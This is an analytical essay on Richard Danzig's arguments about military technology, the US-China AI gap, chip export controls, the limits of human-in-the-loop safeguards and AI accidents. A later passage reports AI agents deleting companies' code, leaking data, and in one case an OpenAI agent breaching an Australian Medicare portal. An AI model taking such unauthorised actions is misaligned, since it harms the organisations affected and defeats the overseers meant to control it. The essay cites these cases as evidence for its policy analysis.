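History only partly supports Danzig's claim. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, when American dominance should have been at its height. Stealth aircraft took much longer to spread. The first American one entered service in 1983, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that advanced weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than the weapons of a century ago. Danzig's claim works much better for things that anyone can buy, such as small drones.

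### Danzig's figures

Danzig is wrong that the US government made up 90% of the world semiconductor market in the early 1980s, when companies were already putting chips into personal computers, video games and cars. He took that number, and the 0.5% he gives for 2017, from a government advisory panel, which got them from the industry's trade association. The 90% figure fits the early 1960s, and integrated circuits rather than all semiconductors. The government bought practically every integrated circuit American firms made in 1962, and under 40% by 1968. Danzig is right that the government's share fell, but most of the fall happened while the United States was still far ahead, so it did not end the country's lead.

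Danzig's figure for research spending has held up better. He says that American civilian research and development was two and a half times the government's. If he is comparing research funded by businesses with research funded by the federal government, the ratio was slightly higher than that in 2015 and about four to one by 2022. The federal government remained the largest funder of basic research. China has nearly caught up with the United States in total research spending, reaching 96% of the American level in 2023 by the OECD's estimate, which adjusts for purchasing power.

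Comparisons of GDP depend on the measure used. Market exchange rates show what a country can buy abroad, while purchasing power adjusts for lower prices at home and is the better guide to what it can pay its own soldiers and shipyards. Danzig doesn't say which measure he used. He expected China's GDP to match that of the United States in about a decade, which must refer to market rates, because International Monetary Fund estimates already put China ahead on purchasing power in 2014. His forecast that China's economy would be 50% larger by about 2050 also looks like a market figure, since the accounting firm PwC forecast in 2017 that it would be 46% larger at market rates and 72% larger at purchasing power.

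China's economy has not caught up with America's at market exchange rates. Its GDP was about 63% of America's in 2017, rose to about three-quarters in 2021, and fell back below two-thirds by 2025. Measured by purchasing power, it was roughly 30% larger than America's by 2025. Danzig's figure of a quarter for America's share of world output also uses market rates, and the share was about the same in 1980. His claim that the share was "more than half" after the war is doubtful. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it at 27% in 1950, measured by purchasing power. America's relative decline is therefore smaller than Danzig suggests, and much of it happened before China's rise.

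### The gap between American and Chinese AI

AI is the best current test of the claim about fast followers. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model four months later and let anyone download it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. These comparisons miss any stronger models that companies haven't released.

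The seven-month lead in AI is short, as Danzig predicted, but it has lasted for years, which he did not predict. A follower that stays seven months behind never catches up, and if progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows even though the delay stays the same. Whether AI is an equalizer depends on how it is used. A hostile government may need only a model good enough to write malware, but when AI competes against AI, the stronger model may win every time.

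Control of chips is the main reason to expect a longer lead. China can study a published model, but it cannot easily copy the machines that make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML produces these machines, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China. The United States has restricted exports of the chips themselves since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity and China had 15%. Computing power also matters after training because it determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once.

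However, the controls only partly limit China's access to advanced chips. Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made chip in a phone in 2023, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than it could before. The controls also don't restrict models that are already public. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chips probably increase America's lead in the quantity of AI more than its lead in quality.

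### A lead that perishes

Danzig returned to the subject in a 2025 RAND Corporation paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*. Its central claim, as he summed it up in his ChinaTalk interview, is that the first mover gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. AI automates the search for flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. The first country to put such AI to use can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, and can plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. The advantage ends once the opponent has put a similar model to use.

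Danzig's 2017 essay made short leads seem a reason for pessimism about superiority, but he now sees them as a reason to hurry. He wants more AI expertise among senior officials, more general knowledge among officers, and closer relations with the companies. He also thinks the Pentagon neglects cyber warfare because it has an army for land and a navy for the sea but no equivalent service for computers. Officers assigned to Cyber Command typically leave after two or three years.

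Danzig says the first mover benefits whether attack or defence has the upper hand. But the benefit is harder to gain in defence, because a defender has to wait for every hospital and water company to install a repair, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't. The credit agency Equifax lost the records of about 147 million people in 2017 through a flaw for which a repair had been available for two months. If the lead lasts about seven months, a government may be more tempted to plant weapons in an opponent's systems than to repair its own, and an opponent who suspects this has a reason to act first.

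Other researchers at RAND doubt that leads must be short or that they are worth racing for. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines how an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, might reinforce itself and become permanent. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think that believing in such an overwhelming and lasting advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They would rather make the United States resilient. Their advice fits Danzig's view of cyber security quite well, since software repairs keep some of their value after a lead is gone.

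The American government followed Danzig's advice poorly in 2026. In March it shut Anthropic out of military supply chains. In April the company announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, which are the kind of temporary advantage Danzig wanted the Pentagon to use.

### The East India Company

In the RAND paper, Danzig compares AI companies to the British East India Company, a trading business founded in 1600 whose army grew to twice the size of Britain's. He cites the historian William Dalrymple, who stresses that the Company, not the British government, conquered India. Danzig argues that private enterprises explored and shaped the new territory, which made relations between governments harder to understand and predict.

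The comparison exaggerates the independence of AI companies. The Company's officers were months away from London by ship, and they had soldiers. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, and the Commerce Department made it withdraw its models simply by issuing an order. Danzig worries most that a company might escape this control if its AI became powerful enough. He told ChinaTalk that he could not imagine leaving a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, under the private control of the leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Its owner could manipulate elections and financial markets. He argues that governments do not let a citizen own an army they cannot defeat, and that superintelligence would be at least as powerful as violence.

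Danzig would prefer the government to get its way through collaboration, and expects regulation if that fails. He also thought collaboration would give companies some influence, because a company working closely with the Pentagon could ask for reassurances in return. Anthropic asked for two such reassurances, and the resulting dispute went to court. Danzig admits he has no satisfying answer to who would keep the government in check, though he hopes allies and even competitors would restrain it somewhat.

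The British Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, tightened its control in 1784, and replaced it with direct rule in 1858, after a rebellion. That solved the problem of a private army for the British, but Indians still had no choice in who ruled them.

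## Why does Danzig expect militaries to lose control of new technology?

Danzig's fourth reason is unintended harm. In the last part of the 2017 essay, he argues that accidents multiply as dangerous technologies spread. Emergent effects multiply too, because one country's decision-making machines may react to another's in ways neither country foresaw. If the liberal state cannot control destructive technologies, whether its own or other people's, Danzig expects "intense demands for a more secure, and I fear authoritarian, form of governance".

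He gives no evidence for this last step, and past accidents mostly count against it. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 weakened an authoritarian government, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called it perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. After the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the United States and Japan regulated nuclear power more strictly. Americans accepted much more surveillance after September 2001, but in response to an attack rather than an accident. Covid fits Danzig's fear better, because voters in many democracies supported lockdowns, but their governments lifted nearly all the restrictions within about two years.

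Nine months after the essay, Danzig expanded the claim about accidents in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for CNAS, the think tank whose board he had once chaired. He wrote it for the national security community and shifted his focus from the political order to what armed forces build and plan for. He predicts that the American security establishment will lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He defines loss of control as any case in which accident, emergent effects or sabotage make a technology do what its owners did not intend, such as a bomb exploding with too much force.

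The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder concerned with global catastrophic risks, paid for the work. Its first grant, of $260,000, let Danzig revise his manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy broadly shared his concerns and thought he was a good person to spread them. It later added $400,352 so that he could speak to more officials, including some abroad. Danzig had drafted the manuscript before the first grant, so the money probably expanded his audience more than it influenced his conclusions.

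### Superiority and accidents

Danzig accepts that the US military should seek technological superiority, but he argues that superiority is not the same as security. New military systems are complex, opaque, novel and interactive, so they fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Superiority is usually justified as a deterrent, but deterrence only influences people who are deciding whether to attack, so it does not prevent accidents. Rivals also copy the technology, often with lower standards and less money for safety. Each American advance therefore tends to spread to less careful users and increases the number of systems that can interact.

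The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, shows that experts can still be surprised. The designers expected about five or six megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached 15 inhabited islands and exposed over 600 people, according to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, an article based on an interview with Danzig about the 2018 report. The accident did not depend on a rival copying the technology, so it supports only the first step of the argument.

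The 1977 influenza epidemic is better evidence that other countries' mistakes can become America's problem. The H1N1 virus behind it was nearly identical to strains from decades earlier, whereas a virus circulating naturally would have changed. Danzig relies on Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall, who think the most plausible explanation is that the virus escaped from a live-vaccine trial. They consider a laboratory accident less plausible and a deliberate release the least plausible. The first reports came from China and the Soviet Union. Within about a year the virus had spread around the world, and American military power could not have deterred it.

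Danzig's example of emergent effects is the outbreak of war in 1914, when the great powers' mobilization plans interacted to produce a war that, he thinks, no nation would have chosen. The plans depended on railways and speed, so each government feared mobilizing second. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without attacking France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. This is the weakest of the three cases because Austria-Hungary did choose a war with Serbia, and some historians believe that Germany's leaders wanted a larger one. The rigidity the Kaiser faced also resulted from a recent decision by his own officers, who had kept a plan for fighting only in the east until they stopped updating it in 1913.

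The events of 2017 illustrate Danzig's whole sequence better than any of these examples: America lost control of a weapon, and within weeks rivals were using it carelessly. The National Security Agency had built a hacking tool, later known as EternalBlue, around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. An unidentified group published the tool in April. In May North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, which locked computers in British hospitals. In June Russia used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to Russian firms and crippled shipping and drug companies elsewhere.

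Danzig's claim that the pursuit of superiority raises the risk holds if rivals follow because the United States went first, as they did with EternalBlue. But if they would have built the same thing anyway, American restraint would only remove the most careful participant. The Soviet Union, for example, was well on its way to a hydrogen bomb before Castle Bravo. The size of the effect therefore differs from one technology to another. This does not undermine Danzig's advice, since he does not ask for restraint.

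### A risk that nobody can measure

Danzig doubts that anyone can reliably estimate these risks. As one example, he cites the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, who calculated the risk from ten laboratories working for a decade on new flu strains that might cause a pandemic. American laboratories at the relevant safety level had recorded four staff infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Ten laboratories over ten years make 100 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%, which Lipsitch and Galvani call nearly 20%. In their calculation, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying that range by 20% gives an outbreak risk of about 1% to 12%.

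People can still act on an estimate with a twelvefold range, since even a 1% risk is high for something that could kill millions. But other experts did not accept the range. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does such research, calculated in 2015 that his own work would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The risk of laboratory infections is also relatively easy to estimate, because laboratories resemble one another and people have counted their failures. No comparable record exists for a new military AI system, and rivals keep their own systems secret.

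Danzig is nevertheless confident that the risks are "rapidly rising". We can know that a risk is rising without knowing its size if the number of dangerous systems grows and each stays about as dangerous as before. But individual systems often become safer. Airlines carry many times more passengers than in the early 1970s and kill far fewer of them. Most of the known accidents with American nuclear weapons happened before 1968, when the air force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, and they became rare even as more countries acquired the bomb.

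Danzig says to learn from experience with nuclear weapons and aviation, so it is odd that he sees no apparent way even to keep the new risks from increasing. He might answer that airlines became safe by publicly investigating hundreds of crashes. Armed forces cannot easily learn that way about weapons they keep secret and seldom use.

### The human in the loop

Many officials promise that a human will approve any use of force by a machine. Danzig thinks this safeguard is of "little and declining benefit". A ship's captain, for instance, sees the enemy ship only as computers have pieced it together from radar, sonar and satellites. If software mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, to use an example from Breaking Defense, the person approving the strike starts from the same mistake. Danzig told ChinaTalk that a president facing a nuclear attack would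 also depend on satellites and models that he was unlikely to understand. He would have 30 minutes at most, only a few of them for the decision itself.

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a paper for the same think tank, makes the best-known case for keeping people involved. Scharre distinguishes three kinds of control. With a human *in* the loop, a machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, it continues unless someone intervenes, and with a human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The damage a faulty system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. If a weapon needs approval for every shot, its operator has a chance to stop it after the first mistake. Without that requirement, it might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type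 might fail in the same way at the same time.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Danzig doubts that a person will catch a system's first error, while Scharre mainly wants somebody there to stop it from being repeated. Scharre also accepts that complex systems will eventually fail, and he hosted the event announced in CNAS's *“Technology Roulette” Report Launch* (2018). His argument works well for drones and missile batteries, whose operators can often see what they have hit. It is less reassuring for nuclear weapons, because a single mistake may be catastrophic.

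During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet and killed its crew of two. According to Breaking Defense, the operator failed to override an automated decision in time. In Scharre's terms, that makes him a human on the loop, which is a weaker safeguard than a human in the loop, though Breaking Defense presents the case as a failure of the human in the loop. The army then ordered the batteries off automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died.

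The standard example on the other side is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of incoming American missiles in September 1983 and judged it to be a malfunction. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* attributes his decision to his understanding of what the machines could not do. Petrov had no better view of the missiles than Danzig's president would have, but he believed that a real attack would not begin with only five. Danzig allows that a president might have a similar intuition. The Stanley Center, which works on nuclear policy, points out that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. Petrov's case therefore supports training officers to doubt their machines much more than it supports merely having a person present.

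Speed may be the better reason to expect the benefit to decline. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that defenders who send every software repair to a human for review will lose to an AI that finds and exploits flaws in minutes. But removing the reviewer is also risky. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update to its security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. This was the kind of simultaneous failure Scharre had worried about.

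### What Danzig would do about it

Because Danzig expects failures, he wants designers to plan from the start to limit the damage and recover. He also wants the military to shift some effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. One of his examples of good design is the expiry date built into Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet is an even better example than he suggests. It escaped from its target and infected tens of thousands of other computers, but did little harm there because its makers had written it to attack only one kind of equipment.

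For new research, Danzig reproduces six questions that Jason Matheny used as director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services:

- How soon could a rival state, or a terrorist group with al Qaeda's former resources, turn the technology into a weapon?
- If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it?
- How might foreign intelligence services misread the programme?
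- Can defences come before the offensive capability, or at least alongside it?
- Can designers make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
- Which outside critics could help answer these questions, and whose opinion would carry weight?

The second question would have been worth asking about EternalBlue. But the people answering these questions usually want their programme to go ahead. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives several reasons why the American military expects too much of new equipment, among them a "can-do" culture and programme managers who misrepresent their projects to win money. The last question is therefore the most important, because outsiders have less to gain from a hopeful answer.

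Danzig's most demanding proposal is to work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and plans for emergencies. He argues that arms control helped limit the number of nuclear powers to nine, when many experts in the 1960s had expected dozens. Software is much harder to count than missiles, so agreements about handling accidents look more promising than limits on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such an agreement in 1972 to prevent collisions and misunderstandings at sea. These arrangements need willing partners, and China's defence minister declined an American call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though Danzig trusts human control less than any other safeguard.

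A more mundane reply to Danzig is that many military accidents come from badly designed software, and that the Pentagon could prevent them by buying better software and testing it with the people who will use it. A week before his essay appeared, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators found that touchscreen steering controls had confused the crew, a problem people could have foreseen, and the navy later decided to return to physical throttles on its destroyers. Danzig could agree and still point out that the Pentagon does not control its rivals' software, and that two well-made systems can interact badly.

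### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Brian Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents". He takes the phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Jackson lists recent cases in which AI agents deleted companies' code, leaked sensitive information or disrupted commercial services. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing agents.

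By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Danzig's broad sense of loss of control covers an agent that does something its owner did not intend, even if it obeys the next command. It also covers Jackson's cases of deleted code. It does not cover fraud with faked videos, because the technology does what the criminal wants, or unemployment caused by AI that works as planned.

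One incident closely resembles what Danzig feared between countries. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. The three-month delay caused embarrassment between allies, but if the countries had been rivals, the government that found the intrusion first might have taken it for an attack. That risk is a good argument for the reporting systems Danzig proposed.

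These cases show that capable companies lose control of their agents in small ways, as Danzig predicted armed forces would. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because companies choose what to publish and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The cases are also civilian, and armed forces publish less.

The Pentagon's preparations are close to the opposite of what Danzig recommended in 2018, though this doesn't prove that an accident is coming. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The strategy also requires adoption of the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release but, according to War on the Rocks, leaves the method to later guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Pentagon's office for responsible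 AI had filled three of its ten posts.

### Does the call for speed contradict the warning?

In his 2025 RAND paper, however, Danzig urged the Pentagon to move quickly to use AI to repair American software and plant means of attack in its opponents' systems.

The strongest argument that Danzig's views are consistent is that he expects rivals to have the same tools within months, whatever the Pentagon does. If the Pentagon moved slowly, it would face others' accidents with unrepaired systems and few people who understood them. Much of what he wants quickly is expertise, which an organisation needs for safety as much as for attack. Jackson makes the related argument that a country that handles AI accidents well may overtake one that reached advanced AI first. Danzig also still worried that a government might mistake an accident for a cyber attack.

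However, organisations in a hurry tend to cut testing, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule shows how officials can write a demand for speed into policy. Danzig's advice to plant code in an opponent's networks is also hard to reconcile with his earlier report. He justifies it as deterrence, but the earlier report said deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. The code would sit unseen among software its creators do not control, and might go off by mistake. It would also lose its value if the opponent repaired the flaw it relied on. Breaking Defense warned in 2018 that cyber weapons create this pressure to "use it or lose it", and compared it to the pressure on governments in 1914.

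Danzig's two positions are consistent on repairs, as long as someone tests the repairs. But to reconcile the positions on planted weapons, he would have to explain how an opponent who found one, or was harmed by one that malfunctioned, would know that the United States had not decided to attack.
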